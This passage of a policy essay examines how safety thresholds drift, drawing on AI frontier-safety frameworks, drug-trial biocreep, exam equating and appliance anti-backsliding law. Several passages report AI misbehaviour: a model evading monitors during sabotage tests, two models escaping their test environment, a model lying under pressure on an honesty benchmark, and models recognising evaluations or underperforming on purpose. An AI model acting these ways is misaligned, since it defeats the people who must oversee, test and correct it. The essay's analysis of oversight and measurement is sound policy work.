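The opposite reading starts from how limited the halt was. OpenAI stopped only the work that failed to meet certain requirements, not Astra's development as a whole. It was writing those requirements at the time, and its chief executive had told the public he wanted the model out soon. OpenAI then judged for itself that it had met the requirements. The two-week training pause is weak evidence for the rule, since it also followed the Hugging Face break-in.

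OpenAI also released Astra with a known weakness in one layer of its protection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers ask it to sabotage a task. OpenAI added that this evidence came mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

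The rule produced a serious response, but a milder one than the framework specified. Most of the problem came from how the rule was drafted. OpenAI set the threshold in 2025 but didn't set the standard for proceeding past it until a valuable model depended on it. Kydland and Prescott would expect the standard to be loosened at that point.

The strict rules for Critical models also did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in, the incident that did the most to change OpenAI's behaviour. Astra was not involved. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that two other models had escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw. One was unreleased, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, below Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that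 OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

A Critical rating interrupted work in August, but by late October OpenAI had widely released a second model at that level as an ordinary product. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra is half the price of its predecessor, that several tiers of ChatGPT subscribers can use it, and that OpenAI recommends it for jobs such as entering invoices into accounting software. Terra keeps the protections built for Astra, and if they work, releasing it may be reasonable. The article still cites the April 2025 framework, so the promised revision had apparently not appeared.

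### Disputed words and a missed number

OpenAI had already faced an argument over a lower threshold. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first coding model, and first model of any kind, that it treated as High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them (Fortune, 2026). The group could find no sign of the safeguards that the framework attached to the High level to guard against misalignment, such as a model deceiving operators or sabotaging safety research.

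OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for such autonomy. Gallagher writes on behalf of the Midas Project, so she is not neutral, but she reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both found the wording clear.

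The framework's wording supports the critics. Its table of thresholds has one column for the risk and another for the required safeguards. In the safeguards column for High cyber capability, OpenAI lists protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" without any condition about autonomy. It mentions long-range autonomy in the column that explains the risk. OpenAI's reading may well match what its drafters intended. If so, they tied a safeguard to a capability they could not measure, and nobody could have known when the safeguard was required. Either way, the company interpreted its own rule after the model was finished, and no outside body had to agree before the release.

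Even a numerical limit can leave room for argument about which models it covers. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a limit based on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies under pressure. Testers first ask the model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. Gallagher reports that xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. She objects that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it carries out tasks by itself, as coding models do.

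xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a figure of 49 per cent. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but she also places it just below the limit, which makes sense only if it is the share of lies.

xAI's limit was observable, binary and tied to an action, and it lasted a week, because xAI could still decide which models it covered. The 49 per cent result recalls the deficits that gathered just under 3 per cent, although a single model can't establish a pattern. Fifty per cent is also an odd place to draw this line. Half is a conspicuous number, but a model that lies under pressure almost half the time is not an honest one.

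Google's trigger for new safety tests was vaguer. Its framework committed it to testing whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an updated version of its Deep Think reasoning mode, which scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Its model Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model. After a gain of more than 50 points, it should have been clear that Google needed to publish a new evaluation.

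### Pressure on the measurement

Holden Karnofsky complained that the consequences of Anthropic's old policy put the people doing the measuring under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as quoted by Gallagher. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable decisions.

Such pressure can distort a result even if nobody lies. Suppose a model is over the threshold and each test has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly clearing it. If the company finds each failing result surprising, checks the method and tests again, up to three times in all, the chance of at least one wrong clearance rises from 20 to 49 per cent. Each repeat may look like good scientific practice, but the company introduces bias by retesting only after unwelcome results.

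This complicates the case for rules. In the earlier example, the threat of a delay persuaded the team to spend 3 on safeguards. But if the team could spend 1 on a convincing report that the model fell short of the threshold, it would do that instead. Heavier consequences give people more reason both to prepare and to find that the model has not crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's decision to declare Astra Critical may be consistent with Karnofsky's argument, because the declaration set the company back a few weeks, whereas Anthropic's leaders feared a pause of years. The two cases fit the idea that companies measure more candidly when they have less to lose from the result.

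A developer can remove the consequence of crossing a threshold, as Anthropic did, or have someone else do the measuring. It can also treat a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule out the capability, as OpenAI did in August. Under this rule, ambiguous results no longer help the company. But tests of dangerous capabilities often stay ambiguous for a long time, as Anthropic found with biology, so the rule may trigger early and hold back harmless models.

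### Lines drawn in computing power

Some legislators have avoided the problem by measuring what goes into a model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report major incidents and protect the model against theft.

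A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. For a standard language model, it is about six times the number of adjustable values in the model multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion values and 15 trillion fragments needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, which is under the limit. Another two trillion fragments would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, which is over the limit.

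A threshold on training compute is about as clear a line as one can draw in AI. Large training runs leave records of chips, electricity and cloud bills, so an inspector can check how much compute was used without judging how dangerous the model is. Before the model exists, when nobody yet has a product to protect, it is already possible to tell whether training will cross the threshold.

The number is a poor measure of danger. The two models above do not differ in any important way. The threshold also weakens as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a 10^25 model with an eighth of the computing and stay well below the limit, so the standard would have loosened even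 though its text was the same. A count of training operations also leaves out whatever a model gains from reasoning for longer when people use it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) therefore recommend using compute thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then choosing safeguards based on tests of what a model can do.

A proxy needs updating as it ages, and the AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Commission could raise the threshold to correct it after many harmless models had crossed it, or because companies wanted to escape the duties. The new figure could be the same in either case. Developers may also argue that a particular model lacks high-impact capabilities despite exceeding the threshold, which brings back the case-by-case judgement that the threshold was supposed to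 replace.

A clear threshold can still be repealed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### A proposal for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues propose keeping thresholds based on danger but giving every company the same minimum and the same procedure for measuring against it, while letting any company set a stricter limit. They argue that when outsiders can't compare or check thresholds, a company with a weak one can claim to be as careful as its competitors, who then feel pressure to match it.

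Their comparison of cyberattack thresholds at three companies shows how much the starting points differ. OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a common floor there looks feasible. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy listed the category without defining a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped it. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level, which Astra crossed.

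The paper puts these different wordings on one scale by converting them into expected harm. For each route an attacker might take, it multiplies the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the damage from each success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. In an invented example, a thousand attempts a year without AI, with a 2 per cent success rate and $1 million of damage per success, would cause $20 million of expected damage. If AI raised the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the total would be $45 million, of which AI added $25 million. The paper then applies a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's own servers counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and publishing the model weights can count as more. If the multiplier for restricted access were 0.2, the added harm would fall to $5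 million.

The calculation makes a developer state its assumptions, so others can challenge them one at a time. It also accounts for safeguards, which a pure capability test leaves out. But the inputs are poor, and the authors describe their own parameter values as illustrations. They anchor the yearly cost of cybercrime worldwide at $500 billion, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. They got further with automated AI research, where they propose to watch for a clear break from the earlier trend in AI progress. They believe this floor already covers the wording of all three companies.

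Expected harm is also easier to understate than a test score. The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances at each stage, from getting into a network to doing damage there. If an assessor lowers the estimate for each of five stages by a fifth, the result falls by about two thirds, though no single reduction looks unreasonable. The assessor can also adjust the multiplier for the type of release, where the authors concede that the evidence is weakest. They intend outside auditors to check the figures, and they acknowledge that enforcement must wait for an oversight body that can audit and impose consequences. A developer working alone could stay under the floor by choosing a favourable estimate of how much its access controls reduce the harm.

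## Measuring against a fixed point in the past

Any estimate of added harm depends on its baseline. Anterola and colleagues use a world without AI as theirs. A developer that used the models already on sale would get a much smaller figure for the same product, because that baseline would already include most of the danger. NASA's reviewers similarly compared each scorched O-ring with damage they had accepted before.

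A fixed baseline is a dated reference point that stays the same when people compare later systems with it. It does not prevent small steps, but comparing the newest system with it shows how much those steps add up to.

### Biocreep in drug trials

Once an effective drug exists for a serious disease, doctors can rarely justify giving trial patients a placebo. Companies often run a non-inferiority trial instead, which aims to show that a new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than an agreed margin. Accepting a small loss can be sensible if the new drug is safer or easier to take. But if each newly approved drug becomes the comparator for the next, the benefit can gradually shrink, a problem called biocreep.

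Suppose the first drug cures 80 per cent of patients and the margin is 5 points. Its first successor may cure 75 per cent, the second 70, and the fifth 55, with each drug within 5 points of the one before it. If every company had to compare its drug with the first one, none could go below 75 per cent.

That is the worst case, and a long run of such large steps is very unlikely. A trial only estimates the cure rate, so regulators usually want the whole 95 per cent confidence interval to lie inside the margin. A drug that is truly 5 points worse then passes 2.5 per cent of the time, and five in a row would pass about once in 100 million attempts. But a drug only 2 points worse passes about half the time in a trial large enough to pass an equally good drug 90 per cent of the time. Five such steps bring the cure rate down to 70 per cent. The third drug in that series, at 74 per cent, would pass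 less than once in 200 trials if it were compared with the original drug.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated the process as chains of trials. Each chain began with one trial against a placebo, followed by ten non-inferiority trials in which a new drug had to keep at least half of the comparator's benefit. They ran 1,000 chains for each combination of assumptions. When a drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial, at most 6 per cent of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and larger trials cut that to 1 per cent. The standard treatment didn't get steadily worse either. In one setting where new drugs were on average somewhat weaker than the first, the typical standard after eleven trials was still as good as the original.

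The results were worse when the comparator's effect faded. The simulation reduced the share of patients whom the drugs could help from 95 to 45 per cent over the chain, as might happen if people who respond well stop joining trials. An ineffective drug was then approved in up to 16.3 per cent of chains. Collecting five times as much data lowered the worst figure only to 10.2 per cent. If the analysts also treated the comparator's estimated benefit as exact, it reached 48 per cent.

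Everson-Stewart and Emerson use a lung cancer drug to show how much that uncertainty matters. In an early trial, patients without docetaxel died at an estimated 1.78 times the rate of patients taking it, but the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.14 to 2.86. If 1.78 were exact, a newer drug, pemetrexed, could be far worse than docetaxel and still be better than no treatment. Once they allowed for the uncertainty and required pemetrexed to keep half of docetaxel's benefit, pemetrexed could pass only if it looked about 1 per cent better than docetaxel in the trial comparing the two.

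*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) is less reassuring about the case where effects stay constant. It found that the risk could be great even then, but it defined failure differently. Everson-Stewart and Emerson looked for drugs that barely beat a placebo, while the 2015 study looked for drugs that had lost a meaningful part of the standard treatment's benefit, such as a weaker antibiotic for pneumonia. Successive drugs can lose much of that benefit before one is no better than a placebo. The study recommends always comparing new drugs with the best available treatment, and setting margins that allow for uncertainty and bias in the estimate of that treatment's effect.

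Companies have a reason to prefer wider margins, because halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, raises the possibility that some margins are wide for this reason. Poorly run trials also make inferior drugs more likely to pass. If a tenth of patients switch to the other treatment, the two groups become more alike, and the chance of passing an inferior drug rises from 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*.

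Researchers have proposed several ways to keep standards from slipping as each new treatment is compared with the last. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the original trials against a placebo. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* proposes finding how far doctors can shorten a course of treatment by testing all the lengths in one trial, so that no shortened course becomes the standard for the next.

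Keeping the original drug as the comparator is not always enough. Suppose bacteria become resistant and the drug that once cured 80 per cent now cures 60. A new drug that cures 58 per cent is within the margin, even though the comparator is still the original drug. The comparison relies on what statisticians call the constancy assumption, the belief that the drug's old effect still holds. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) lists changes that can undermine it, including better accompanying care, new diagnostic criteria and different doses. The fixed point should be the original drug's benefit over no treatment, as measured at a known date. Even that figure may be wrong. In the setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined most closely, the chains in which ineffective drugs were eventually approved had started,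 on average, with a higher estimate of the first drug's benefit.

### How exam boards keep a scale steady

Exam boards want a score to mean the same thing every year, but they can't reuse a whole exam, because students pass on the questions. Instead, they repeat a small set of anchor questions and use the answers to adjust for differences in difficulty, a procedure called equating.

For example, last year's students averaged 60 out of 100 on the test and 12 out of 20 on the anchor questions. This year's students also average 60, on a new test, but only 10 on the same anchors. They seem weaker, so the new test must have been easier. If past results show that each anchor point corresponds to about 4 points on the old test, this year's students would have averaged about 52 on it, so the board subtracts 8 points.

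Equating can drift too if each exam is linked only to a recent one. In 1977, an advisory panel reported that the SAT, the American college admission test, had become roughly ten points easier in the decade to 1973, on a scale from 200 to 800, despite regular equating.

The College Board, which owns the SAT, later moved the scale deliberately. It had set the average verbal score at 500 in 1941. By 1995 the average was 428, partly because a much broader range of students now took the test. The Board recentred the scale that year around students from 1990, and the same group that averaged 428 on the old scale averaged 504 on the new one. The Board had a good reason for the change, since scores had bunched in the lower half of the scale, and it published tables for converting between old and new scores. But a college that kept its minimum verbal score at 500 had in effect lowered its requirement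 by about 80 points on the old scale.

The US government's National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) updates the content of its main assessment from time to time, but a separate long-term trend assessment has tracked reading since 1971 and mathematics since 1973 on fixed scales. Thirteen-year-olds averaged 271 in mathematics in 2023, 14 points lower than in 2012 but still above the 1973 average of 266. Comparing the 2023 result only with the previous test would have shown the latest fall but not the gain since 1973.

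Test results can stop being comparable over time even when the questions stay the same. In 1986, reading scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) fell so sharply that its researchers doubted them. They gave old and new test booklets to comparable groups of students and traced much of the fall to changes in the order and timing of the questions. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick, who led the investigation, concluded in 1990 that anyone measuring change should not change the measure. When NAEP replaced outdated material in 2004, it gave both the old and new versions so that it could link their results.

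### The dates in AI thresholds

Two developers have written dated baselines into their capability thresholds. OpenAI counts a model as High for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would. That baseline excludes ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, and all later chatbots.

The date matters because successive models resemble each other. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model raises a novice's chance of success by a third over the last one. A reviewer who compares each model only with its predecessor sees the same modest increase every time, but after six releases the chance has grown more than fivefold. OpenAI first treated a model as High for biology in July 2025. With a fixed baseline, a later model of equal ability can't fall below the High threshold just because the help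 it gives novices has become common.

OpenAI uses 2024 as the baseline for measuring AI self-improvement. A model is rated High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model can reach Critical in two ways, one of which is to cause a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024.

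Anthropic's threshold for automated research is two years of progress compressed into one, measured against the pace from 2018 to 2024. If progress sped up by 40 per cent a year, it would pass double the baseline pace in the third year. If each year were compared only with the one before, the increase would always be 40 per cent, and progress would never reach the threshold.

OpenAI's threshold for "High" cyber capability isn't tied to a fixed date. A model meets it if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, and every new hacking tool can change which bottlenecks exist. OpenAI's general test for which dangers to track mentions the tools available in 2021, but only as an example.

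A fixed baseline can also exaggerate a danger. If laboratories that sell DNA have become better at screening orders since 2021, a novice with the same technical help is now less likely to succeed. OpenAI would have good reason to count that improvement, but it can do so when estimating the remaining risk, without changing the date in the capability threshold.

When OpenAI finishes rewriting its framework, the new version could keep 2021 and 2024 or replace them with later years. Moving the biological baseline to 2025 would include much of the help that current chatbots give in the baseline, without any other change to the sentence.

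Human ability is another possible reference. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman support limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Human ability changes slowly, so it is a steadier reference than rival models. Anyone making this comparison would still have to specify whether the people can use AI, because their ability with it rises whenever the models improve.

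### Marginal risk and the models already on sale

Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to what already exists. There is a good case for measuring it, because if anyone can download a model that gives a certain kind of dangerous help, a company that withholds an equally capable one prevents little harm. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues centred their analysis on marginal risk and criticised many studies of misuse for not checking what people could already do with existing technology such as web search.

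Web search is a fairly stable comparison. A baseline that includes the latest AI models is less stable, because each release raises it for the next developer. If two companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts a risk 10 per cent above the other's latest, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times the original, even though neither company took a large step. This is biocreep with two manufacturers, and a model whose weights are public can't be withdrawn to lower the baseline again.

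An Anthropic experiment shows how much the choice of baseline matters. For its 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company asked participants to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42 and those with Opus 4 scored 63. The groups were small, so the figures are rough. The Opus 4 group scored about 2.5 times as high as the internet-only group, but only 1.5 times as high as the group with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day with lighter safeguards.

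OpenAI's framework uses both kinds of baseline. It measures biological capability against 2021, but when its Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, one of the factors is the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. A rival's release can't stop a model from being High, but it can affect what OpenAI thinks it must do about it. (The framework separately sets conditions for lowering safeguards after such a release.)

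Anthropic keeps the two measures more separate. Williams and Freund report that it assesses overall as well as marginal risk in its Risk Reports, and that both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if the case for going ahead relies partly on marginal risk. The company therefore has to write down the total risk, and people above the product team have a chance to notice when the same argument keeps being used. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how much total risk would be too much once rivals have raised it.

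### What breaks a frozen evaluation

A fixed baseline needs measurements that stay comparable over time, but AI tests quickly stop being useful for this. The most familiar cause is saturation, when models get nearly everything right. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all the company's existing cyber tests and could solve almost every task in Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, with 30 attempts at each. A far more dangerous successor could get the same scores. Chance also obscures real differences between scores just below the maximum. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 97 per cent has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it is hard to distinguish from 99.

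Scores can also rise because the questions have leaked into the training data. To measure this, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic questions, and kept them private. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), they reported that some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the leading models of the time showed little sign of memorising.

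Some test questions contain errors. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues checked thousands of questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). They estimated that 6.5 per cent contained errors, and found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they examined. FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported in 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers it checked in Humanity's Last Exam, a much newer and harder test. These errors lower the highest score a model can earn honestly. If 6.5 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge should score about 93.5 per cent, or slightly more with luck, and a model that scores much higher has probably been exposed to the key.

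Correcting the errors makes scores on the repaired test no longer comparable with the old ones. A developer could also choose which questions to call flawed after seeing which ones its model got right.

Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for a human baseline and 50 per cent for guessing. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of the company's automated audits. If each generation recognises the same scenarios more easily, a falling rate of bad behaviour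 could mean that the models are safer or only that they are better at spotting the test.

OpenAI's framework recommends that testers account for a model's deliberate underperformance, either by finding a test method that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. The second option makes the result safer to act on but harder to compare with earlier scores, unless testers make the same adjustment each time.

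Finally, nobody can recreate the baseline conditions. OpenAI's thresholds require a comparison with researchers as they worked in 2024 and novices with the tools of 2021. Today's search engines put AI-written answers above their results, and today's novices may have used chatbots for years. METR had a similar problem when it tried to repeat its 2025 trial of how AI affects the speed of experienced programmers, who did some tasks with AI and others without. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The tasks that remain are an unrepresentative sample, and removing AI no longer recreates the earlier working conditions.

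Models can also become unavailable. In March 2023 OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, an early coding model on which researchers had based about a hundred papers. OpenAI later kept access open for some researchers.

### Keeping the comparison alive

Keeping some test questions private is the simplest remedy for leaks. Testers can publish half of a test for scrutiny and keep a matched half private. If a model does much better on the public half, those questions have probably leaked. But the private half stays useful only as long as nobody records it. Testers who reach a model through the developer's servers send the developer every question, so they need a promise, preferably one they can check, that the developer will not store the questions or train on them.

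Sealing does nothing about saturation, which requires harder questions. Here AI testers can copy NAEP and run the old and new tests together on the same models for a while. Anson Ho and colleagues generalised this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many models and tests on one scale. Their method assumes that a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

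expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. A model 2 units stronger scores 88 per cent, and two further gains of 2 units raise the score to 98 and then 99.8 per cent. The last gain barely changes the score on the old test, but it produces a much larger change on a harder one. Models that have taken both tests link them, in place of the anchor questions. The links are weaker if few models have taken both, and a scale built from general tests is a poor measure of a specialised danger such as the ability to grow a virus.

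Keeping old models helps separate changes in the models from changes in how people test them. Suppose a model scored 40 per cent in 2024 and its successor scores 60 in 2026 with better software around it. If the old model scores 50 with the new software, half of the gain came from the software. A safety standard still has to count that half, because attackers can use better software too. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single capability measurement as a lower bound, so an old model could cross a threshold years after its release with its weights unchanged.

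In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That makes such tests possible, provided it also keeps the software needed to run the models and gives someone a reason to do the testing. Human baselines are harder to preserve, and the nearest equivalent is to run control groups early and record in detail what resources they had and how they performed, so that later testers can compare results.

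A developer also has less reason to pay for a comparison with an older baseline when its newest model looks safe next to the last one. The National Assessment of Educational Progress has struggled to maintain this kind of comparison even with government backing. It last completed its long-term trend assessment for 17-year-olds in 2012. The pandemic stopped the next one, and the US Department of Education cancelled its replacement in February 2025.

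## Rules that make loosening harder than tightening

A fixed baseline shows how far a standard has moved, but it doesn't stop anyone from moving it. Some laws try to prevent loosening with what lawyers call an anti-backsliding rule, which lets officials tighten a standard but not weaken it.

Whoever drafts a rule that makes standards harder to loosen than to tighten has to decide who sets the floor, what counts as going below it, which exceptions to allow, and who can sue a violator. Americans have fought over nearly all of these points in household appliance law.

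### The appliance law

Congress first tried to cut the energy use of appliances in 1975, with labels and voluntary targets. In 1978 it told the Department of Energy to set binding standards instead. The department missed several deadlines and in 1983 decided to set no standards for any of nine priority products. A federal court found that the evidence did not support this decision, but ten years after the original law, no standards were in place.

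In 1987, following a compromise between an environmental group and manufacturers, Congress wrote the first federal appliance efficiency standards into statute and ordered the Department of Energy to review them on a schedule. Under the same law, the Secretary of Energy may not "prescribe any amended standard" that raises the maximum energy use, or lowers the minimum efficiency, of a covered product (now 42 U.S.C. § 6295(o)(1)). After each review, the department can therefore only tighten a standard or leave it unchanged.

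Weakening is easy to recognise here because most of the standards are numbers. An air conditioner's SEER rating is the cooling it delivers over a season divided by the electricity it uses. Congress set the minimum at 10 for the most common type. For the same cooling, a unit rated 12 uses 17 per cent less electricity than one rated 10, and a unit rated 13 uses 23 per cent less. The rule against weakening standards has no exception for new evidence. Anyone harmed by a new standard has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

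### The air conditioner case

The leading case on the rule is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. On 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush became president, the department published a minimum rating of 13 that the previous administration had prepared. Manufacturers would have to meet it from January 2006, but it was due to enter the federal rulebook on 21 February 2001. The new administration postponed that date, then suspended it indefinitely, and in May 2002 replaced the 13 with a 12. It also defined when the anti-backsliding rule took hold. A standard would become a floor only after its effective date had passed or the department had finished reconsidering it, whichever came later.

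Ten states sued, along with consumer and environmental groups. A rating of 12 was still stricter than the 10 that manufacturers then had to meet, so the dispute was about whether the floor had already risen to 13. The Second Circuit held that it rose when the 13 standard was published. Under the department's definition, the department would have controlled both of the events that create a floor. By postponing or reconsidering a standard indefinitely, it could have escaped a provision Congress wrote to restrain it. The judges also gave little weight to an interpretation the department produced after the lawsuits began. The 13 standard took effect in 2006, as first planned.

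### The rollbacks of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Department of Energy announced 24 actions to remove or reduce energy and water standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026) counts 21 formal proposals among them. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOE Announces New Wave of Energy Efficiency Rollbacks* (2025), the department now argued that rescinding a standard differs from prescribing an amended one, and that the only floor is the level in the statute. On that reading, the department could have lowered the air conditioner rating from 13 to as low as 10.

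Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can't Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025), a post on an environmental law blog, objects that this would return requirements to where they were decades ago and that it violates the statute. The department's position is also hard to reconcile with the air conditioner case, in which a rating above the statutory level was still unlawful. A 1987 Senate report, which the Second Circuit quoted, gives the department some support by describing the floor as the standards "established by the legislation".

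In *Energy Conservation Program* (2025), the Department of Energy tentatively concluded that its standards for compact washing machines had been unlawful from the start. Congress had set figures only for "standard-size" washers, and the department questioned whether it had ever had the power to regulate smaller ones. If a court agreed, compact washers would have no minimum standard. The department also argued that the standards made washing take longer, and it announced a policy of proposing to eliminate any standard that the statute does not require.

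*DOE Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Portend Clashes With States* (Lev, Hodges and Neal, 2026) still described the department as considering the cutbacks in November 2026, eighteen months after it proposed them. Two of the 24 actions had taken effect, ending regulation of the products they covered. The anti-backsliding rule may have slowed the rest by making them legally risky, but the department says revising a standard usually takes at least three years anyway.

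Opponents of the standards found faster routes that the rule does not cover. In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act to revoke three recent standards, for walk-in coolers and freezers, commercial refrigerators and one kind of gas water heater. The act lets simple majorities in both houses cancel a new regulation if the president signs. It also bars an agency from reissuing a cancelled regulation in substantially the same form without new legislation, which made these standards harder to tighten than to loosen.

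Courts provided another way to loosen standards. An administration that can't weaken a standard can still stop defending it. In June 2026 the Supreme Court set aside a ruling in favour of standards for furnaces and commercial water heaters. The government had prompted this by telling the justices that it now thought the standards rested on a flawed reading of the law, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Reopens DOE's Rarely Challenged Efficiency Standards* (2026). In August a federal appeals court struck down the standards for stoves and ovens because the department had used a fast-track procedure meant for uncontroversial rules, as KSL's *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens* reports.

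Such a rule can also make the next standard harder to write. In July 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2026) proposed procedures that the department would have to follow whenever its actions might tighten standards. A new standard would generally have to cut a product's energy use by 10 per cent or save at least 2 quadrillion British thermal units over 30 years. The DOE Alumni Network's *DOE’s Proposed Process Rule Revisions* (2026) objects that the procedures would remain optional when the department loosens standards. The Congressional Research Service calculated that an earlier threshold, of 0.3 quadrillion units, would have stopped 14 of the 26 revisions completed from 2013 to 2017, although those 14 provided only 8 per cent of the energy saved.

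In February 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would end the reviews held every six years and let the Secretary revoke a standard after a petition. The bill then went to a Senate committee.

### Changing the measure, and the Clean Water Act's exceptions

A single number makes it easy to see when someone has weakened a standard, but regulators sometimes change what they measure. In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency replaced a limit on ozone averaged over one hour with a limit averaged over eight. A city can pass either test and fail the other. The Clean Air Act has its own anti-backsliding provision, and the D.C. Circuit (2009), another federal appeals court, held that the agency had violated that provision when adapting its rules to the new measure. AI developers replace their tests far more often than governments replace air quality standards. A one-way rule for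 AI would therefore have to keep the old safeguards in force until someone showed that the new test was at least as demanding.

The Clean Water Act of 1972 shows how to write exceptions. Factories and sewage works need permits to discharge into rivers, and the permits last no more than five years, so every renewal is an opportunity to relax the limits. Section 402(o), which Congress added in 1987, generally prevents a regulator from renewing a permit with looser limits than before. With some restrictions, the regulator may make an exception if:

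- the facility has changed substantially since the last permit
- new information has appeared that would have justified a looser limit at the time
- the regulator made a technical or legal mistake in certain limits set case by case
- events outside the permit holder's control make a looser limit necessary, and no reasonable remedy exists
- the holder has received one of several other modifications that the act allows
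- the holder has installed the required equipment and run it properly, but still cannot meet the limit.

Even then, the new limit can't be looser than the current national guidelines or cause the river to breach its water quality standard.

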